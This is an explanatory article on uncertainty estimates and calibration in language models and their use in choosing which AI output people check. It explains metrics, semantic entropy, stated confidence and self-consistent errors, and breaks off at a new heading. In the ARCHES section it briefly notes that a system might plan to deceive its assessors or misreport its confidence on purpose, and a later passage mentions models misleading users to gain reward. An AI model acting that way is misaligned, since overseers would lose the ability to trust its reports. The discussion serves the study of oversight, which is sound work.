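# Uncertainty estimates in AI systems and their use in monitoring and delegation

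## What uncertainty and calibration mean, and why they matter for handing work to AI

An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely an AI system's output is to be wrong. It can be a probability, a score or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Weather forecasters had worked out how to grade uncertainty estimates by 1950. The subject has become more pressing since people began handing whole pieces of work to AI systems, because these systems produce more text, code and analysis than anyone can read. People therefore have to choose what to check, and to choose well they need to know which parts are most likely to be wrong.

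### More output than people can check

Software teams already face this problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than before the team adopted AI coding tools. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The complaint is common outside software too. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 people in 159 countries what they want from AI and what they fear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*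 (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that their most frequent concern was unreliability, including the burden of verifying AI output.

In a simple model from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the share of output that gets checked falls when volume grows faster than staff. Suppose that software can do 20% of the checking and the available staff can cover half of the rest. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of the output gets checked. If the volume doubles and the staff does not grow, people cover only a quarter of their part, and the share falls to 40%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the gap between output and checking will widen, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. Its model predicts that firms will respond by deploying unverified work, since slowing down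 is expensive.

Uncertainty estimates can change which outputs the same number of reviewers check, a choice that the model in *Execution and Evaluation* leaves out. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for AI-produced research results, takes this approach. It records each claim and refers it to a person if the checking tools disagree, the result is inconclusive or the claim has more than one reading.

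### The case for calibrated confidence

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out an early version of the argument. It describes 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, including "calibrated confidence reports". By its standard, a system is calibrated if its confidence roughly matches its success rate. For example, about 90% of the statements it rates as 89–91% likely to be true should turn out true.

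They explain the point with a story about investments. Bob offers Alice an investment that he says has a 99% chance of doubling by the end of the year. Alice finds that only 65% of the investments he previously sold as having "over a 95% chance of doubling" actually doubled, so she discounts his claim. Charlie makes the same 99% claim. He has no track record, but Alice learns that he has done almost no market research, so she discounts his figure too. A confidence figure is useful only if a track record or a good reason supports it, and the same is true when the figure comes from a machine.

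Critch and Krueger see several uses for confidence estimates with such a record. Developers could require a powerful system to act conservatively or shut down when its confidence in its own decisions is low. Low confidence could also trigger more human oversight. A system that learns from human feedback could make better use of a limited supply by requesting feedback where it is least certain. For this last use, choosing questions by confidence only has to work better than choosing them at random. Their most ambitious proposal is to ask, before anyone deploys a powerful system, for a calibrated probability that it is safe to deploy.

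They also name two ways this could go wrong. Confidence methods might speed up AI development and then fail on the most powerful systems, where people need them most. Calibrated safety reports may also be much harder to get for a system that can plan to deceive the people assessing it. The argument for confidence reports is therefore strongest for honest mistakes and much weaker for a system that misreports on purpose.

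Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make a similar case for everyday systems. They want machine learning systems that "know what they don't know," such as a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer or a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. People could then use the system where it does well and avoid harm where it does badly. Their main example is a program that reads retinal scans. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it rates as having an 80% chance of disease do show disease. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but a verdict of "probably healthy" would cover both.

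People waste time checking work that didn't need it when a system is underconfident, and miss failures when it is overconfident. Rudner and Toner warn especially against false reassurance, because a system can be highly confident and wrong when its input is unlike anything in its training data. People who rely on its estimates have to plan for that.

### Where a language model's probabilities come from

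A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68.

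That figure is the chance that the model would produce this exact string, not the chance that the string is true. Rudner and Toner point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to one question. The probability is split among them, so each can look doubtful even when the fact is not in doubt. The technical literature also distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, which everyday speech mixes up. Liu and colleagues use "uncertainty" for how widely the possible answers to a question spread, and "confidence" only in relation to a particular answer.

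Training shapes these probabilities in the stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, developers train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data to produce a base model. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to its intended use through further training. Developers may train it on a narrower set of examples, or reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a mathematical solution is correct.

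Fine-tuning makes models more useful but can make their probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on instructions and human preferences damages this calibration even when accuracy rises. Rudner and Toner give a more general reason to distrust raw scores. Developers train models to produce accurate outputs, which do not require calibrated probabilities. A program that reads handwritten postcodes has to divide 100% among the ten digits even when the image contains no digit.

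A user can also ask a model how sure it is, but the confidence it states is often too high. In one test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

### Doubt in the task and doubt in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the task itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin toss, for which no extra training data or context would support a better forecast than 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from information the model lacks and could in principle learn, such as a date missing from its training data.

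For language models, most aleatoric uncertainty of practical interest comes from vague requests. "What is the capital of this country?" has no single answer until someone names the country. Even trivia questions can be vague in this way. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. It also cites a count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

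The distinction matters because each kind of doubt has a different remedy. If a system doesn't know which country the user had in mind, it should ask, because searching won't settle the question. If the request is clear but a fact is missing, the system should look it up or hand the case to someone who knows, because asking the user usually wastes time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and add that a system cannot determine which of the two to do from a single overall score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead recommend declining to answer when the uncertainty is aleatoric. That suits the coin, where there is nothing to ask, better than the vague request.

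There is a standard formula for separating the two. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is: one bit for a fair coin, zero for a certainty. Take a collection of models that all fit the training data. Then:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models

The models' average entropy is the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty, and their disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two models both give heads a 50% chance. Their combined forecast is 50%, and the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails. The combined forecast is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but each model alone has zero entropy. The whole bit is therefore disagreement, and evidence about which model is right would remove it.

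The formula is hard to apply to a chatbot. Lin and colleagues observe that a deployed language model is one fixed set of weights, so there is no second model whose predictions could differ from its own. The epistemic part is therefore zero, and the model's ignorance is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. To get around this, researchers use substitutes, such as several fine-tuned variants of one model.

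Kirchhof and colleagues think there is a deeper problem, which is that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. When one model is certain of heads and the other of tails, the formula gives the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. Another definition counts the candidate models that haven't been ruled out, and since only two are left, it gives a value close to the lowest. They also report experiments across many estimation methods in which the supposedly separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean an identical ordering). In conversation the two kinds are even harder to separate, because a follow-up question can remove doubt that had looked irreducible.

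These are good objections to treating the two as separate quantities that a program can measure. They are weaker objections to the practical distinction, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful if people say what they want the estimate for. In delegation, the useful question is who or what could supply the missing information.

### Calibration and discrimination in one example

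Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 70 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right. Its overall accuracy is 65%, or 130 out of 200.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In this example, the 60% answers are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% answers are right only 70% of the time, so they are overconfident by 20 points. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the confidence levels are too high or too low. The system's confidence discriminates slightly, because its 90% answers are right somewhat more often than its 60% answers.

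Three measures are in common use:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, the groups are equally large, and the ECE is 0.10.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 49, and dividing by 200 gives 0.245.
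- AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The 130 right and 70 wrong answers form 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 of them. Another 4,500 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is 5,050 / 9,100, or about 0.555.

If every confidence figure is replaced with 65%, the ECE drops to 0, because the overall accuracy is 65%, and the Brier score improves to 0.2275. But all the answers now have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and nobody could use the figures to pick out errors. The table compares these two cases with two more. In one, the original 90% is corrected to 70%. The other is an imaginary system with the same overall accuracy but much better discrimination, which gets 95 of its 100 high-confidence answers right and 35 of its 100 low-confidence ones.

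| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 100 least confident answers (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 40 |
| 65% throughout | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 | 35 on average |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 | 40 |
| 95% and 35% | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.83 | 65 |

The last column is what matters to a reviewer. The first row shows the original system, and the third shows it after recalibration, which means adjusting confidence scores after training so that they match observed accuracy. Recalibration corrects the scores without changing their order, so the reviewer finds the same 40 errors as before, five more than by checking at random. With the imaginary system, the reviewer finds 65 errors for the same amount of work.

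The constant 65% beats the original system on the Brier score because the original system's overconfidence hurts its score more than its weak discrimination helps. Lin and colleagues describe a way to split the score into parts. The base term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.2275 here. Miscalibration adds to it, and separating easy cases from hard ones subtracts from it. The original system's overconfidence adds 0.02 and its weak discrimination subtracts only 0.0025, which brings its score to 0.245. The constant has neither adjustment, so its score is 0.2275.

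Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 90% gives an average score of 0.25, while stating 70% gives 0.21 (lower is better). A system can bring its ECE to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the second row shows.

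### Why one measure is not enough

ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If 80 of the answers given 60% confidence were right instead of 60, that group would be underconfident by 20 points, the other group would be overconfident by 20, and the ECE would be 0.20. If the same 200 answers were put into one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, so the errors would cancel out and the ECE would be 0.

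Real evaluations use more groups than that, typically ten or more, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Models tend to report a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small change in a boundary can move many answers to a different group at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 groups and 20. A small difference in ECE between two systems therefore means little unless the grouping was the same. Large differences persist when the grouping changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE with between 5 and 25 groups, and the two models it tested were always much worse calibrated in other languages than in English.

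An average can also hide a large gap in one group of answers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group, for uses where a big error would do serious harm. In the original example it is 0.20, twice the ECE, and it comes from the answers given with 90% confidence. A busy person would leave these unchecked, expecting 10 errors in every 100 answers and getting 30.

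Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC does not measure whether scores match how often the system is correct. They are right when the decision is how much work to leave unchecked, since that requires a forecast of how many errors will get through, and only calibrated scores provide one. But someone who has time to review 100 of 200 items needs to choose which ones, and a miscalibrated score that ranks the items well is more useful for that than a calibrated score that is the same for every item. Handing work to AI usually involves both decisions.

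In practice, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser, and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, and on simulated customer-service tasks discrimination generally improved too. On GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Someone who looked only at calibration would have wrongly concluded that these agents had become better at flagging their own failures on GAIA.

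High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to be underconfident, to 0.367 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A system that reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25 if each answer were marked simply right or wrong.

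All these measures depend on correct grading. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, 24 contained errors. An agent that confidently solves such a task can still be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty, and it then counts as overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, measured calibration improved markedly. Long, open-ended answers are even harder to grade, because a report can be partly right and there may be no single correct text to compare it with.

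Answers on multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests are already graded, so calculating a calibration score would only require recording the model's confidence in each answer. Developers rarely publish calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration figures, which showed that calibration got worse after training on human feedback.

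## Confidence computed from output probabilities and repeated answers

The least compute-intensive way to estimate a language model's confidence is to use its token probabilities directly. Another way, which takes more compute, is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Both approaches find many errors, but they often miss errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

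### The probability of a whole answer

Confidence is easiest to compute for multiple-choice questions. If the model replies with a single letter, the probability it gives that letter is its confidence in the answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) applied this method to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

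The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. A reviewer who used this product to choose which answers to check would pick long ones just because they were long. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Converted back to a probability, the average is 0.9 for both answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this score, including perplexity, which is 1 divided by the converted average.

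Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose that 19 tokens of an answer each have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, the year of a battle, has a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean is still 0.93. Some researchers use the probability of the least probable token instead, but it may be low only because the wording is unusual. Others give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also average over length, but they acknowledge that the practice has little theoretical justification.

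Averaging also doesn't account for the way different wordings of the same answer split its probability. The P(True) method avoids this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of "True" as the confidence.

### What training does to the probabilities

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why base models tend to be well calibrated and why further training can change that, as it did with GPT-4. They also test the explanation on newer models.

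In pre-training, the model incurs a penalty for each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer and 30% on another for a group of questions, but the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Miscalibration therefore leaves room for an easy improvement, which pre-training tends to make. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pre-training makes all such improvements, and have only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

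Training that rewards good answers can instead push a model's probability of giving an answer above that answer's chance of being right. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and its best answer to some question has a 60% chance of being right. It earns most by giving that answer every time, so training pushes its probability of giving the answer towards 100%, even though the answer's chance of being right is still 60%.

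To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied with a phrase or a full sentence. Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

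The base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, so fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. A third version, which had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Fine-tuning on example answers keeps the same kind of penalty as pre-training, while preference training replaces it.

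Among base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Size mattered less in these models than the results in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* might suggest. That paper proposed that calibration may improve as models grow.

According to the theory, a model is calibrated only if, before it starts writing, it can predict how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation. As the theory predicts, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Surprisingly, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples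 than its accuracy would justify. Models with further training were underconfident on the easier mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, that models which reason step by step are usually better calibrated. The two results may be compatible, since Abbasli and colleagues tested general question answering and the failures that Nakkiran and colleagues found were in mathematics. But it would be unsafe to assume that reasoning improves or harms a model's calibration without testing the model on the task in question.

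### Correcting the probabilities with a temperature

Temperature scaling is a simple form of recalibration. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, a model that gave two options 90% and 10% ends up with 75% and 25%, because odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 3 to 1. Temperatures above 1 reduce an overconfident model's confidence, and temperatures below 1 increase an underconfident model's confidence. A developer chooses T by finding the value that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers to a set of questions.

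The correction never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Like other kinds of recalibration, it does little to improve discrimination. With only two options, it doesn't change the ranking of questions by confidence.

The size of the correction shows how far post-training can distort the probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model as a reference to correct a post-trained model without labelled questions. With Google's small Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the method cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on examples and then trained with DPO, the ECE on medical multiple-choice questions fell from 0.252 to 0.054. The paper treats temperature scaling with labelled questions from the same test as the best such a method could do.

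These methods all require access to the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide in a usable form. GPT-4 did not expose them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but later did. Even full access may not help much with a reasoning model. Its reasoning has usually settled the answer before it writes the final tokens, so those tokens can have a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Sampling several complete answers avoids this problem because each sample includes fresh reasoning, and it requires only the text.

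### Semantic entropy

The best-known way to measure agreement between samples is semantic entropy, which works as follows:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
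3. The software takes the share of answers in each group as the probability p of that meaning, and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". If six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names something else, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, however they were worded, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

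This version counts answers and needs no access to probabilities. The original weights each answer by its token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any particular answer, so in the example it is 0.90 whether the user receives the most common answer or the least common one. The share of samples that agree with the answer given is a better guide to confidence in that answer. It is 60% for the most common answer and 10% for the least common. Entropy can rank questions for review, but it is not a probability of error. Forecasting how many answers will be wrong takes an extra step, such as measuring past error rates at each level of entropy.

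Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the background passages that come with some questions, because the models made too few errors with them. For each question they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, and an eleventh with very little randomness to grade as right or wrong.

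Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning it ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 79% of pairs. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691. P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage could shrink in more capable models.

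The software has to split longer texts into separate claims first. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little written about them online. Software extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. This method separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once the most doubtful 20% of claims had been rejected, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

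Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one example, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups. It then flagged a correct answer as doubtful because of a difference that probably did not matter to the user.

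### Wrong answers that repeat

Even the strongest current models give inconsistent answers to some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

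These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the exam started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. They do show that models still make errors that repeated sampling can detect. An error shows up as disagreement when a model answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, but a model that makes the same mistake on every run looks certain.

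Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They warn that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception, makes systematic reasoning errors or misleads users in pursuit of a reward.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

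Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, become a more serious problem as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a larger one makes 18, and that 10 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Disagreement between samples could reveal up to 30 of the small model's errors but at most 8 of the larger model's, so a greater share of the larger model's errors would go unnoticed.

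Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using questions from the same set as the test questions.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
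| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied across samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. Its poor result on these self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is 0, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy. A wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one, which counts as half, so the AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee a poor result for them. All of them, including the probe, did worse on self-consistent errors.

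The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes a model's most likely answer even more common than it is at 1. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is then about 4%. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 94%, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to 40%. Some of the errors they counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied at a higher temperature. The models they tested also date from 2024, so the proportions may differ in current systems.

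A second model can catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This may be partly because the larger model knows more, but smaller models helped too. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answers, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3B Llama model and to 0.879 with the 70B one. Disagreement between different models therefore provides information that repeated answers from one model cannot, but it still misses mistakes the models share.

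### The cost of repeated answers

Generating an answer already produces its token probabilities, but generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Xia and colleagues point out that these extra answers account for most of the computation, since the small classifiers that can compare them need much less. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. The number of checks therefore grows with disagreement, from 18 for ten answers with the same meaning to 90 for ten with different meanings.

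Fewer samples cost less but are more likely to miss alternative answers. If a model gives an alternative answer 5% of the time, ten samples will fail to include it in about 60% of cases, so an entropy of 0 does not prove that the model would never answer differently. The cost of repeated sampling is easiest to justify when answers are short and errors would have serious consequences. Another option is to train a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, which requires only one pass through the model.

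## Confidence that models state in words, and how people read it

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. This works with any model that produces text, even if its developer keeps the token probabilities private, and it adds only a few tokens. Stated confidence also refers to what an answer means. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word fits the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the claim is false, but a model that rates the claim as a whole may give it low confidence.

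A model generates a confidence rating such as "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the figure may have little to do with how often the model is right.

### Ways to ask

A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, such as a percentage, or as a choice from a labelled scale running from "no chance" to "almost certain". Models also hedge without being asked, in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

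To measure the calibration of phrases, researchers must convert them into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two conversions. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase meant to them. The other used the model's accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions, so if its "likely" answers were right 70% of the time, "likely" counted as 70%. The choice made a large difference on questions that invite common misconceptions, where GPT-4's phrases had an ECE of 0.241 with the survey's numbers and 0.082 with the accuracy-based ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a third conversion, which spaces the phrases evenly between 0 and 1.

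A model can give its confidence together with the answer or in a second step. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies reasoning models that give the score after the reasoning and the final answer. Xiong and colleagues also tried asking for the confidence in a separate conversation, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Asking before the model answers could save the computation needed to answer, but the model then has no answer to judge.

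One method is to prompt a model for several guesses, with a probability for each. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

### Two early results

Tian and colleagues tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Few of the models exposed their token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table gives GPT-4's ECE, where lower is better.

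| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated percentage, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated percentage, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted with the model's own record | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement on all three sets, and it was still better after temperature scaling of both. The result did not hold for every model. Claude 1 was worse at stating its confidence than the OpenAI models, and Llama 2 improved less consistently.

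The ranking of answers improved much less than the calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by progressively dropping the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.950 on trivia and a single stated percentage scored 0.937. On science questions, the scores were 0.820 and 0.843. Stating a percentage helped a lot only on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.622 and agreement scored 0.462.

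Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions that included arithmetic, dates, common sense and professional law. Most of the confidence values the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its average ECE was 0.18 and its average AUROC only 0.627. The other four models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance.

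When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but the identical scores could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

One study compared five ways of asking a model for its confidence, and none was consistently the best. Measuring agreement among repeated answers helped more. When GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, agreement gave an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for a single stated confidence. On the mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927.

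The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the same comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a single prompt asking for several guesses had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among repeated answers, but its AUROC was clearly worse, at 0.652 against 0.730. Both papers therefore suggest that a good prompt can make stated confidence about as well calibrated as agreement, or better. Repeated answers are more useful for finding errors, especially in calculations.

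### What later tests found

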